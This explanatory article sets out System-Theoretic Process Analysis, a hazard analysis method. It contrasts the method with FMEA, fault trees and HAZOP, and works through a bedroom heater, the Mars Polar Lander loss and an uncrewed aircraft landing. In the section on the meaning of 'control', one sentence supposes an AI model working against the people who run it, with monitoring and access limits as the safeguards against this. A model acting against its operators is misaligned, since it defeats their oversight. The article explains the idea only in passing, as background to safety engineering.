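# System-Theoretic Process Analysis: its case against analysing hazards part by part, and its use for AI systems

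## Hazard analysis, requirements and safety as a control problem

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding out, before an accident, how a system could cause one. Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it with colleagues in the 2000s. The analyst models who or what controls each part of a system, then searches the model for commands that would be dangerous and for information that a decision-maker needs but does not get. With older methods, analysts look mainly for failures of parts or for departures from what the designers intended. Leveson (2026) reports in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that STPA is widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, but less in chemical and other process plants. Safety researchers also apply it to AI systems.

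### Losses, hazards and requirements

STPA is a form of hazard analysis, which Leveson describes in the opening chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013) as "investigating an accident before it happens". The aim is to find the combinations of events and conditions that could lead to harm while designers can still remove or guard against them.

In their *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as any outcome that the system's stakeholders regard as unacceptable, such as death, injury, pollution, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive data. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case surrounding conditions. In their example of a nuclear power station, the hazard is a release of radioactive material, because the station's engineers control it. Whether a release kills anyone depends partly on the wind and the distance to the nearest town, which the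 engineers do not control.

Other bodies define "hazard" more broadly. ICAO's *STPA* (2024), a guide from the International Civil Aviation Organization, gives both the handbook's definition and ICAO's own, under which a hazard can be a condition or an object that might contribute to an accident. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, defines a hazard as any source of potential harm. A hot heating element is a hazard under the IEC's definition but not in STPA, where a hazard must be a state of the whole system.

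A large system has too many parts for everyone to design against one sentence such as "aircraft must not come too close to objects on the ground", so engineers use requirement decomposition. They turn each hazard into a safety constraint, a condition on behaviour that must hold to prevent the hazard, and then divide the constraint into requirements for individual parts. Leveson and Thomas use aircraft brakes as an example. One constraint is that the aircraft must slow at a set rate within a set time of landing or of an abandoned take-off. To meet it, the wheel brakes must slow the wheels on command, the brake control unit must engage the brakes automatically on landing, and the flight crew must decide when to brake, monitor the automatic braking and take over by hand if it malfunctions.

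Translating a system-level safety constraint into a requirement on a component can introduce assumptions. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) gives the example of a chemical reactor in which cooling water must be flowing whenever catalyst starts to flow. For the control software, this becomes a requirement to open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Meeting that requirement ensures that water is flowing only if the supply behind the valve works.

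Engineers use traceability, which means recording links in both directions between each loss or hazard and the constraints, tests and decisions that address it. In the brake example, each duty is labelled with the number of the constraint it serves. The specification of a large system can run to thousands of pages, and when someone proposes a change, the links let engineers find what else must change without starting the analysis again.

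A bedroom heater is enough to show the whole chain. A thermostat switches the heater on when the air is below 20 °C and off when it reaches 20 °C. A cut-out, which is a separate safety switch with its own sensor, breaks the circuit at 28 °C in case the thermostat sticks. Both sit in one wall unit in the hall, just outside the bedroom door. In the handbook's notation, with the links in brackets, the designers might write:

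- L-1: A person falls ill or dies from heat.
- H-1: Bedroom air rises above 30 °C [L-1].
- SC-1: Bedroom air must stay at or below 30 °C [H-1].
- R-1: The thermostat must switch the heater off when its sensor reads 20 °C or more [SC-1].
- R-2: The cut-out must break the circuit when its sensor reads 28 °C or more [SC-1].

### Three established methods

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists a system's parts, writes down the ways each could fail, and reasons forward to the effect on the system. In an FMEA table for the heater, one row would record that the thermostat's contacts weld shut, the heater stays on, and the cut-out breaks the circuit at 28 °C. Another would record that the cut-out jams closed, with no effect as long as the thermostat works. Early in the Apollo project, a calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back.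 Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) recount in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that this result discouraged NASA from making such calculations, and that the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until after the Challenger accident of 1986.

In fault tree analysis (FTA), the analyst instead starts with one unwanted outcome, the top event, and works backward to its causes. Logic gates join the causes, with an OR gate where any one is enough and an AND gate where all must occur together. If the top event is "bedroom air above 30 °C", the heater's tree joins "thermostat stuck on" and "cut-out stuck closed" with an AND gate. The analyst can then calculate the top event's probability. Suppose the thermostat sticks on a given night with probability 1 in 10,000, and the cut-out is out of order with probability 1 in 1,000. If the two faults are independent,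 the top event has a probability of 1 in 10 million. Stamatelatos and colleagues caution that a fault tree covers only one top event and only the faults that the analyst judges realistic.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the designer's intention. Under the international standard for the method, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), a team of specialists divides the system into parts and states what each part should do. The team then tests each property of the part against a list of guide words. The basic ones are "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than", and others cover timing and order. For the heater, the intention is bedroom air at about 20 °C. For "more", the team asks what could make the room hotter, what would follow, and what would stop it. HAZOP looks for any kind of deviation from the intention, whereas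 FMEA and FTA look mainly for failures and faults.

Leveson and Thomas class all three as decomposition-based analysis, in which the analyst splits the system into parts, functions or chains of events, examines each, and combines the results. They object that some hazards arise from interactions between the parts.

### STAMP and the control loop

Every method of hazard analysis is based on some account of how accidents happen. According to Leveson, the three older methods are based on a chain of events in which one failure or deviation leads directly to the next. STPA is based on the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), which attributes accidents to inadequate control of behaviour, whether or not a part has failed. The basic concept in STAMP is the constraint rather than the event. A failure such as a broken valve is one way for a constraint to go unenforced, but Leveson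 claims there are many others.

The unit of analysis in STAMP is the control loop, which has five elements.

| Element | Meaning | On the heater |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | A person, team, program, model or device that issues commands to constrain a process | The thermostat |
| Command | What the controller can order; STPA's own term is "control action" | Heater on, heater off |
| Controlled process | What the commands act on | The heater and the bedroom air |
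| Feedback | Information that returns to the controller about the process | The sensor's temperature reading |
| Process model | What the controller takes to be true of the process | "Below 20 °C" or "20 °C or above" |

In a continuous loop, feedback updates the process model, the controller uses that model to choose a command, and the command changes the process, which produces new feedback. Leveson notes that a thermostat needs a process model of only one or two variables, while air traffic control needs a very large one. A person's process model is called a mental model.

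Leveson takes four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the system, have a model of it, and be able to find out what state it is in. In *STPA Introduction*, a tutorial for newcomers, Thomas (2024) attributes accidents to failures to meet these conditions.

The heater can violate SC-1 with every part working. On a winter night, somebody shuts the bedroom door and the hall cools to 15 °C. The thermostat's sensor correctly reads the hall's temperature as 15 °C, so the thermostat keeps the heater on. The cut-out's sensor also reads 15 °C, so the cut-out leaves the circuit closed. By early morning the bedroom has reached 33 °C. R-1 and R-2 both hold, but SC-1 does not, because the two requirements refer to the sensor readings and SC-1 refers to the bedroom's air temperature, which matched those readings only while the door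 was open.

In STAMP's terms, the problem is the feedback. The thermostat's process model is "below 20 °C", which is true of the hall but false of the room the heater is warming, so Ashby's condition about finding out the system's state no longer holds. The cut-out does not help, because its sensor is in the same place. The figure of 1 in 10 million does not cover this case, because it includes only nights when both devices are out of order.

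A good analyst could also catch this with the older methods. Someone in a HAZOP session might think of the door when the team reaches the guide word "more", and a fault tree can include any event that bears on the outcome, including a shut door. But with either method, the analyst has to think of the door first. Someone working from the control loop routinely has to ask where the feedback comes from and whether it could be wrong about the process.

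Real systems contain many loops, one above another. A parent who sets the thermostat's dial is controlling a process that includes the thermostat. Seeing the dial at 20 °C, the parent may well assume that the bedroom is at 20 °C, and so have the same false process model as the device. The manufacturer, which writes the installation instructions, and the regulator, which approves the product, are above the parent. Leveson models managers and government agencies in the same way as software and valves.

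"Control" therefore has a very broad meaning here, and Leveson and Thomas warn non-engineers that it does not imply a military style of authority. It covers anything that constrains behaviour, including maintenance routines, law, insurance, workplace culture and people's own self-interest. It does not always need a control loop. An element too weak to bring the room above 30 °C would make the heater inherently safe. A fuse beside the bed that melts at 30 °C and cuts the current would be a passive control, which relies on physics alone. With an active control such as the thermostat, something must detect the condition and respond to it, so more can go wrong. The word often has a narrower meaning in AI safety, where "AI control" usually means safeguards, such as monitoring and limits on access, that should prevent harm even if a model is working against the people who run it. In STPA, those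 safeguards are controls, and so are training procedures, staff rotas and licence conditions.

### The four steps and their origin

STPA turns this model of accidents into a procedure with four steps:

1. The analyst and the stakeholders settle which losses to prevent, which hazards could lead to them, and where the boundary of the system lies.
2. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of the controllers, the processes they control, their commands and the feedback they receive.
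3. The analyst goes through the commands one by one and looks for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in a given context because a controller gives them, does not give them, mistimes them or applies them for too long or too short a time.
4. The analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur or why a safe command would not take effect.

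STPA draws on older ideas. One is systems theory, the study of how the behaviour of a whole arises from interactions among its parts, which engineers first used on the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. Leveson also drew on Jens Rasmussen's model of how ordinary pressures on cost and output push an organisation towards an accident. She set out STAMP in the 2004 paper. Her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World* (dated 2012 in some later works) presented two techniques built on STAMP: STPA, for use before an accident, and Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), for investigating one afterwards. The 2018 handbook, which Leveson and Thomas wrote for practitioners, is the usual guide to carrying out an STPA. It leaves out references to other work, so readers who want the theory have to go back to the book and the 2004 paper.

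## Why analysing parts separately can miss hazards

An engineer can find the weight of a large machine by weighing its parts and adding up the results, because a gearbox weighs the same on the bench as in the machine. Leveson and Thomas argue that safety can't be calculated this way because it is an emergent property, meaning one that depends on how the parts interact. An emergent hazard arises from those interactions, and nobody can see it by examining any part alone. They object that decomposition-based analysis relies on assumptions that held well enough for older electromechanical machines but that software and human decisions often violate.

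### What decomposition assumes

Analysing parts separately assumes that each part behaves the same on its own as it does in the system. Leveson and Thomas give a counterexample from Ioana Koglbauer of the University of Graz. A flight simulator had the same rudder pedals as the certified aircraft, but the pedals often broke in the simulator and not in the aircraft. When a real aircraft brakes to a stop, the pilot feels its nose dip slightly. The simulator's software did not reproduce the dip, so pilots pressed the pedals harder and for longer than they needed to. An engineer who examined only the pedals might have ordered stronger ones. A program's behaviour also depends on which inputs arrive and when, and someone testing the program in isolation will supply only the inputs they expect.

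Decomposition also assumes that parts interact in few and known ways. Weight and cost used to limit the number of connections. *A System Safety Assessment of an Unmanned, Solar-Powered Stratospheric Aircraft* (Stoll, 2020) argues that digital systems let designers add functions to an aircraft with almost no extra weight, which increases the number of interactions. Leveson and Thomas take an example from Gregg Bartley and Barbara Lingberg of the US Federal Aviation Administration. A flap controller sends other systems a single yes-or-no signal, "flaps extended". This could mean that the flaps have left the "up" position, which happens almost at once, or that they have reached the first extended setting, which can take 5 to 10 seconds. It could also mean only that the pilot has moved the lever, and if the hydraulics have failed, the flaps may not have moved at all. If the flap team changes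 from one meaning to another, the interface document stays the same, and the teams whose systems use the signal may never hear of the change.

The remaining assumption is that accidents start with a failure, and that failures are random events whose rate engineers can estimate. This suits parts such as relays, which wear out, but software does not wear out. According to Leveson, software leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended and that behaviour is unsafe in the surrounding system. Michael Jackson similarly argues in *Engineering and Software Engineering* that most of the serious failures in software development have causes other than a program's failure to meet its specification. In *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*, Rising and Leveson attribute most modern launch vehicle accidents to design errors and other factors unrelated to the reliability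 of parts.

People's mistakes are often not random, because people act on what they believe about the situation. When a Tupolev airliner landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment. Listing this in a fault tree as "pilot error" with a probability would hide its cause in the design of the reverser logic.

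### When every part meets its requirements

The argument becomes more exact when it is about requirements. Suppose a system has two parts, A and B. Specification SA sets out what A must do, and SB what B must do. E is what the engineers assume about the environment, and C is the safety constraint on the whole system. Meeting the two specifications guarantees C only if

SA ∧ SB ∧ E ⇒ C

where ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". E must also be true.

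Projects usually test the parts separately, which gives evidence that A meets SA and B meets SB. They also keep traceability links to show that somebody derived SA and SB from C. A link records its author's judgement that a requirement helps to satisfy a constraint, but it is not evidence that the requirements together are enough. The implication gap is that a project can pass every test and have every link in place even though meeting SA and SB does not guarantee C.

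For the bedroom heater, SA is the thermostat's requirement (R-1), SB is the cut-out's (R-2), and C is the 30 °C limit on the bedroom air (SC-1). An engineer who tried to prove the implication would need an assumption such as that the sensors never read more than 2 °C below the temperature of the bedroom air. With that added to E, the proof is short. If the bedroom reaches 30 °C, the cut-out's sensor reads at least 28 °C, so the cut-out has already broken the circuit and the room gets no hotter. The proof also assumes that nothing else warms the room and that the heater cools at once. The assumption about the sensors can be false, as it was on the night with the shut door. Someone who only tested the two devices and traced the requirements would have had no reason to write that assumption down.

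Analysing parts separately can also miss hazards caused by missing requirements. In an article about their use of STPA for USENIX, a computing association, Google's reliability engineers point out that a design might implement its requirements flawlessly while requirements it needs for safety are wrong or absent.

Dividing a constraint into requirements for parts is still sound if the engineers state E, check that it is true and verify the implication.

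### The loss of Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999. The signal stopped as expected when the spacecraft turned to enter the atmosphere, but never resumed. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the project for NASA, set up a review board, whose findings appear in JPL's *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss* (2000).

The lander came down first on a parachute and then on descent engines. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and treated two consecutive "touchdown" readings from one leg as a landing.

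The lander's legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while it was still on its parachute, and the movement could make a sensor briefly signal touchdown. In most ground tests the false signal lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. Any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to cover two readings, and the software would then store "touchdown" for that leg and keep it.

About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown data. It first checked whether any sensor was stuck on. By then the legs had stopped moving and the sensors read correctly, so the software marked them as good. It then found the stored "touchdown" and shut down the engines. According to Casani's *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* (2000), the lander would then have been falling at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22, against a planned 2.4. Engineers on the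 next lander project fixed the fault with a line of code that resets the stored value.

Casani, who chaired the board, called the evidence for this explanation compelling. But he told the committee that no flight data confirm it, so the board could not rule out other causes.

The system engineers had foreseen false signals. They required the software not to use touchdown data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, later changed to 40. They meant this to protect against failed sensors and momentary signals, but they did not state this purpose in the requirement. When engineers turned the system requirements into a software specification, they carried over everything about the touchdown sensors except this requirement. The specification still required two consecutive readings from a good sensor, but without specifying when they had to occur, so on a literal reading the software met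 it.

Leveson and Thomas suggest that the software engineers decided to start the touchdown software early to even out the load on the processor. According to JPL, the early start was a system requirement, which the project had adopted because sudden changes in load had caused trouble on other missions. The requirement was sensible, but it was safe only when combined with the sentence that went missing.

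Different teams held the knowledge that could have saved the mission. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code without considering those signals, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not at the meeting. In June 1998 a team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, which might have exposed the fault, but an error in a wiring drawing had left the sensors wrongly connected. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but they did not unfold the legs again. In another test, the software correctly handled a simulated sensor that was stuck on, which gave the engineers some confidence in the design. Engineers found the fault only when one of them, testing the next lander, pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the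 engines shut down.

The case is good evidence that a system can be lost while its parts do what their specifications require. It is weaker evidence that decomposition was to blame, because ordinary care with requirements might have prevented the loss. Checking each system requirement against the software specification would have revealed one with no matching software requirement. The board also thought that testing whether the software ignored early sensor data could have caught the error. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) draws the lesson that neither the software specification nor the test plans had called for immunity to momentary signals.

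But restoring the missing sentence might not have fixed the problem. Above 40 metres, the software stored touchdown data but did not act on it. A programmer could have read "use" as "act on" and left the code unchanged, while the system engineers believed they had dealt with the problem.

### Multiplying failure rates that are not independent

Analysing parts separately can also make a probability estimate wrong. Multiplying the probabilities at an AND gate is correct only if the failures are independent. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, warns that they may not be if something such as temperature or vibration affects the failure rates. Failures can also be dependent when two parts rely on the same wrong assumption, even if neither part is under any stress.

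The heater's nightly figure of 1 in 10 million is the product of 1 in 10,000 for the thermostat and 1 in 1,000 for the cut-out. Now let q be the probability that the door is shut and the hall is cold, so that both sensors are wrong about the bedroom, and suppose that the room always overheats on such nights. The probability of overheating is then

P = q + (1 − q) × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000

If q is 1 in 1,000, P is also about 1 in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the original estimate. If the manufacturer makes both devices ten times more reliable, the product of their failure rates falls a hundredfold, but P falls by only about 0.01 per cent. The original estimate of 1 in 10 million would be right to within a factor of two only if a shut door and a cold hall coincided no more than about once in 27,000 years.

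Leveson and Thomas describe a real case involving lithium-ion batteries on an airliner. The manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had valves and fans to clear smoke. The malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them, so the valves could not move, however reliable they were.

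A fault tree gives only the probability of reaching the hazard through the causes that somebody listed, so a figure such as 1 in 10 million can be mistaken for the probability of the hazard itself. The arithmetic is sound, and adding the shut door through an OR gate would correct the heater's figure.

### "Cannot find" or "does not prompt for"

Leveson and Thomas write that decompositional analysis "cannot identify" causes such as errors in software requirements and flaws in system design. Thomas makes a weaker claim about fault trees in his 2012 report. He calls them a powerful way to analyse combinations of failures, but objects that they give the analyst no systematic method for finding the causes in the first place.

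For fault trees and HAZOP, the arguments support only the weak claim. The strong claim is closer to being true of FMEA, because each row of an FMEA table starts with the failure of a part, and neither a shut door nor an ambiguous word in a specification is a part failure. Leveson's position in 2026 is milder than the handbook's wording. She says her approach extends the old assumptions about accidents rather than discarding them, and she calls HAZOP very powerful.

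An analyst can put a design error in a fault tree as easily as a broken valve. After the loss, JPL's own investigators found such an error when a fault tree of suspected failures led them to examine the code. The lander's software was designed to switch to a backup receiver if no command arrived for a set time. After landing, however, it would start that countdown only once it had received a command, which was impossible if the main receiver had failed. Reviews and tests before launch had missed this error, and the board recommended that future projects consider a fault tree analysis before planning their tests. But the investigators had an advantage over designers, because they already knew that the spacecraft had gone silent.

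Thomas shows that analysts can miss causes that a fault tree could have included. One tree for an aircraft collision avoidance system includes a conflict alert failing to appear and a controller mistaking it for a false alarm, but not a controller failing to notice it. Another, for new airspace procedures, includes an air traffic controller checking a speed difference incorrectly, but not forgetting to check it. He adds that analysts often ignore software errors or put them all in a single box labelled "software failure". Two examples chosen by a critic cannot show how common such omissions are, but they do show that readers cannot rely on a finished tree to tell what the analysts forgot.

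Peter Ladkin, a safety researcher at the University of Bielefeld, agrees with much of the criticism but not with the remedy. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761* (Ladkin, 2014), he says that the usual aviation methods missed a software error that made a Boeing 777 pitch unexpectedly in 2005. He says they also missed the way an Airbus A330's flight control computers could accept false sensor data, which led to an accident in 2008. He thinks it should be clear that these methods could never have found the 777 error. That is close to the strong claim, though he means FMEA and fault trees as engineers commonly carry them out. He would rather add checks for correctness and completeness to those methods than have engineers learn "an entire sociological-system model".

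Ladkin's group re-analysed a textbook example, a pressure vessel for which several authors, including Leveson, had drawn fault trees. The group first analysed the causes in the vessel's control loops and then converted the result into a fault tree, which Ladkin considers more complete than the earlier ones. If he is right, a fault tree can represent the causes that an analysis of control loops finds, but in this case the group needed that analysis to find them.

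### Signals, contracts and common causes

HAZOP counts against the strong claim, because the team can apply its guide words to what flows between parts and not only search for broken ones. If a team had applied the guide word "early" to the lander's touchdown signal, it would have asked what could produce the signal before landing, and a mechanical engineer who knew about the leg test could have answered.

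The weak claim is more persuasive when a system's intended behaviour is itself unsafe. In the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, an automatic protection system closed off the gas discharge to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended. Because the gas could no longer escape, the pressure rose until the reactor exploded. A HAZOP team might have found this hazard by considering the deviation "more pressure", but only if it asked whether a protective device that was working properly could be the cause.

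Others have adapted the older methods to software, and McDermid describes such work in *Software Hazard and Safety Analysis*. Like Leveson, McDermid starts from the premise that safety is a property of the system and that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe. Leveson responded in 2026 that attempts to extend the older methods to software have not succeeded in practice, but she cites no evaluation to support this.

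Assume-guarantee contracts directly address the implication gap. For each part, engineers write down what it assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. To combine the parts, they must show that another part's guarantee or a stated fact about the environment satisfies each assumption, and that the guarantees together imply C. A contract for the flaps would fix one meaning of "flaps extended", and a change of meaning would break it. The contract for the lander's touchdown software would have had to include the assumption that two consecutive readings occur only on the ground, which nobody could have guaranteed after the leg test of June 1997.

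Leveson's general criticism of formal proof also applies to contracts. In a magazine column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she writes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", and that complete discrete mathematical models of complex physical systems do not exist. If engineers modelled the hall and the bedroom as a single space, they could prove that the heater satisfies its constraint, but the room would still overheat with the door shut. Contracts are therefore a good defence against assumptions that contradict each other, but they help less when nobody has noticed that an assumption is being made.

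Aviation engineers also check for false independence. The industry guidelines that Stoll examines include common cause analysis, a set of checks for anything that could defeat several safeguards at once. In common mode analysis, engineers use checklists to test whether failures that a fault tree treats as independent really are. In zonal safety analysis, they look for problems between systems installed close together. These checks are meant to find dependencies like the power supply in the battery case, and a checklist item about sensors in the same place would also catch the heater. But Stoll points out that, besides independence, failure-based methods require that the design contain no hazard when every part works as intended, and common cause analysis does not establish that.

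### STPA divides its search too

STPA also divides a problem, because the analyst takes one command at a time. In the USENIX article, Google's engineers describe four types of unsafe control action and four kinds of scenario to examine for each. Leveson and Thomas define systems as things that people can separate into components, as long as they keep track of the interactions. The difference from the older methods is that an STPA analyst studies each command together with the process it acts on, the feedback, and the controller's beliefs.

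An example from Google shows why STPA can help. One of Google's programs automatically reduces the computing quota of any service that seems to use less than its share. The engineers had paid close attention to the program's calculations but understood the usage figures fed into it less well. In 2021 the program received a figure that was too low for a critical service and calculated a new quota far below what the service was using. The cut took effect several weeks later and caused a major outage. Analysts using STPA routinely ask, for every command, what would happen if the feedback were wrong.

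The division also limits what STPA can find. If two controllers share a power supply but the diagram shows only commands and feedback, an analyst can check every command without noticing the connection. Even for what the diagram does show, the standard questions don't guarantee a complete analysis. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, Ladkin (2016) recounts how Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, used formal analysis to show that the hazard analysis of an example in Leveson's book was incomplete. Jan Sanders, a member of Ladkin's group, then found features that Jackson had missed.

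Sanders used a method that starts with a list of every object in the system, its properties and its relations to other objects. The method counts something as a hazard only if it can be described in those terms. Ladkin calls the result relative completeness. Analysts can show that they have covered everything on the list, but must then ask what it leaves out. In an STPA, the control structure serves as the list. A reviewer can check that the analyst examined every command in it, but needs another source, such as the people who built and run the system, to find out whether a command or a physical influence is missing.

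## Setting the losses and hazards and drawing the control structure

In *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, Bowers and Thomas teach the method using the landing of an uncrewed aircraft. An automatic controller lands the aircraft while an operator on the ground supervises. The controller aborts the landing if it judges that the crosswind, the part of the wind that blows across the runway, is too strong. It has no reading of the wind at the runway, so it measures the sideslip, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from one side. It does this while the aircraft is still well above the ground, and treats the result as a measure of the crosswind below. The operator can ask the controller to land or force a landing that it would otherwise abort.

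### Losses and the boundary of the system

To find the losses, Leveson and Thomas suggest listing the stakeholders, asking what each of them values, and writing down the loss of it. For the landing, the stakeholders include the aircraft's owner, the customers and anyone near the runway. Bowers and Thomas give no losses for their case, but an analyst might write:

- L-1: Death or injury of a person.
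- L-2: Loss of the aircraft, or damage to it.
- L-3: Damage to other property.
- L-4: Failure of the mission.

Losses are described without reference to parts or causes, so "brake failure" and "human error" do not belong on the list. A loss need not concern safety. In *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator*, McCafferty and Bumgardner analysed a remotely piloted scale model of an Airbus A320 with electric propellers. They counted a failure to collect test data as a loss, which they think flight testers may often overlook with their traditional method. Every later finding traces back to a loss, so stakeholders who rank the losses can also rank the findings.

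The analyst also has to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers have some control over. The wind is therefore outside the system, but a wind instrument beside the runway is inside it if the designers could install one or get its readings.

That rule still leaves open how wide to draw the boundary. A software team that can change only its own program might include just the aircraft and the automatic controller, which would keep the analysis quick. The operator would then be outside the system, and the analysis could not explain why the operator might hesitate to force a landing. Including the operator and the ground station would let the team analyse disagreements between the operator and the program. An even wider boundary would include the airfield's weather service and the managers who decide which instruments to buy, but the analysis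 would take longer and need more people who know how those organisations work. For the landing, the middle boundary is enough to show the main problem.

McCafferty and Bumgardner analysed commands from the ground station and ground crew to the aircraft, and the crew's dealings with air traffic control, but left out most of what happened inside the aircraft. This omission was reasonable because they had experience and a failure analysis from earlier work, the design was already fixed, and time and money were short. Partway through, the team found that it had not fully covered the dangers to people on the ground, so it extended the analysis to ground and laboratory tests. One hazard it added was exposure to high electrical power, radio waves or moving propellers.

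Analysts can also limit the work by restricting which situations they consider. Berger (2024), in *STPA Guide*, a manual from the Finnish research centre VTT, suggests leaving out maintenance and restarts, reducing the number of vehicles and people, or assuming certain weather. Berger warns that taking a case out of its surroundings can make the analysis invalid, and advises teams to make each exclusion deliberately and consult people who know the system. Restricting the landing example to calm days, for instance, would exclude the wind and so miss the problem.

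### Hazards as states of the system

With the boundary set, the analyst writes the hazards. For the landing, they could be:

- H-1: The aircraft comes closer than the minimum distance to people, other aircraft or obstacles [L-1 to L-4].
- H-2: The aircraft touches the ground off the runway, or outside its limits for speed, descent rate or sideways drift [L-1 to L-4].
- H-3: The aircraft is in the air with too little fuel to complete a landing [L-1 to L-4].

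Each hazard is a state of the whole aircraft that the designers never want. "The aircraft is in flight" is not a hazard, although flight can end in a crash, because the aircraft has to fly to do its job.

H-2 leaves the cause open, so it covers a broken instrument, a missing one, a bad decision by the operator and an unpredictable gust. If it had read "The crosswind sensor fails", it would have named a part and only one possible cause of a bad landing, and the team would have looked for faults in a sensor that the aircraft does not have.

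"The aircraft is in an unsafe fuel state" has a different fault, which is that it's circular. The list of hazards is supposed to define "unsafe", so a hazard can't use the word. H-3 states the condition, which engineers can quantify once they know how much fuel an approach uses.

Guides disagree about whether a hazard must refer to the overall system. Leveson and Thomas require it, whereas Berger lets a hazard refer to any element, as in "Actuators activate when there are people nearby". Another of Berger's examples, "Machine moves when people are nearby", is better because it also covers a machine that rolls downhill with its actuators off.

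Leveson and Thomas also suggest combining hazards if there are more than about seven to ten. A long list usually contains detail that belongs in later steps, and it makes omissions harder for reviewers to notice. The analyst can later divide a broad hazard into sub-hazards. H-2, for example, could be divided into sub-hazards for speed, descent rate and drift.

### Turning hazards into constraints

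To get the safety constraints, the analyst inverts each hazard:

- SC-1: The aircraft must keep at least the minimum distance from people, other aircraft and obstacles [H-1].
- SC-2: The aircraft must touch the ground only on the runway and within its limits for speed, descent rate and sideways drift [H-2].
- SC-3: While in the air, the aircraft must have enough fuel to complete a landing [H-3].
- SC-4: If the aircraft no longer has enough fuel to complete a landing, the system must detect this and keep the aircraft away from people [H-3].

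SC-4 applies when SC-3 has failed. In *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, a workshop by MIT and Google, Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) write a pair of constraints like this for every hazard. In their example of an online service, one constraint requires that users can reach the service, and the other requires that the on-call engineers are told if users cannot.

None of the four constraints prescribes a solution. A constraint such as "the aircraft must carry a wind sensor" would rule out sending the aircraft a reading from the airfield, which might be cheaper and more accurate.

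Inverting a hazard can produce a constraint that does not rule the hazard out. McCafferty and Bumgardner list the hazard "Aircraft performance is limited" and pair it with the constraint that the aircraft's power systems must operate within limits. An aircraft that is too heavy could meet that constraint and still perform badly.

Writing the constraints side by side also exposes a conflict. Aborting a landing in a strong crosswind helps satisfy SC-2, but another approach uses fuel that SC-3 requires the aircraft to keep. When the crosswind is strong and fuel is low, a person or an automated system has to choose between landing and aborting, and needs information about both the crosswind and the fuel level to choose well. The control structure shows who or what makes that choice and what information they receive.

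### From responsibilities to feedback

To build the control structure, Leveson and Thomas first assign each controller responsibility for some of the constraints. They then work out which commands it needs, what information it needs to use them, and what feedback will provide that information. In their aircraft brake example, the brake control unit must pulse the brakes during a skid. It therefore needs information about whether the aircraft is skidding, which the wheel speeds can provide.

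The same reasoning gives this table for the landing:

| Controller | Responsibility | Command | What it must know | Feedback and other information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic controller | Keep clear of obstacles and touch down within limits [SC-1, SC-2] | Steering and throttle | Position, height, speed, descent rate, nearby obstacles | Readings from the aircraft's sensors |
| Automatic controller | Abort if the crosswind at the runway is too strong [SC-2] | Abort landing | Crosswind at the runway | None from the runway, only sideslip at altitude |
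| Remote operator | Bring the aircraft in while it has enough fuel [SC-3] | Request landing | Fuel remaining | Fuel reading |
| Remote operator | Overrule the controller if another approach would use too much fuel [SC-2, SC-3] | Force landing | Fuel remaining, crosswind at the runway, whether the controller will abort | Fuel reading, crosswind report from the ground, no warning of an abort |

The "What it must know" column lists what each controller's process model contains. Drawn as a diagram, the system has three boxes, with the operator at the top, the automatic controller in the middle and the aircraft at the bottom. Downward arrows carry commands. The operator sends "request landing" and "force landing" to the controller, which sends steering, throttle and "abort landing" to the aircraft. Upward arrows carry feedback. The aircraft sends its sensor readings, including sideslip and fuel,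 to the controller, which sends the fuel level and a landing confirmation to the operator. A sideways arrow carries the crosswind report from the ground to the operator.

An arrow means that a controller can send a command, but the command may not have its intended effect. For example, the automatic controller can receive "request landing" and still abort.

The control structure has no arrow carrying the crosswind reading at the runway to the automatic controller, which needs it to decide whether to abort. An analyst can see this gap without assuming that any part has failed. An FMEA table would have no row for the missing instrument, because it lists only the parts in the design.

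The operator has heard that the crosswind on the ground is acceptable, but nothing in the diagram passes this to the controller. The operator also doesn't learn what crosswind the controller has inferred. Bowers and Thomas add that the landing confirmation does not take the crosswind into account and can mislead the operator. They also list a missing crosswind measurement that somebody had considered redundant. The operator can therefore expect a landing when the controller is about to abort it, even though every device is working.

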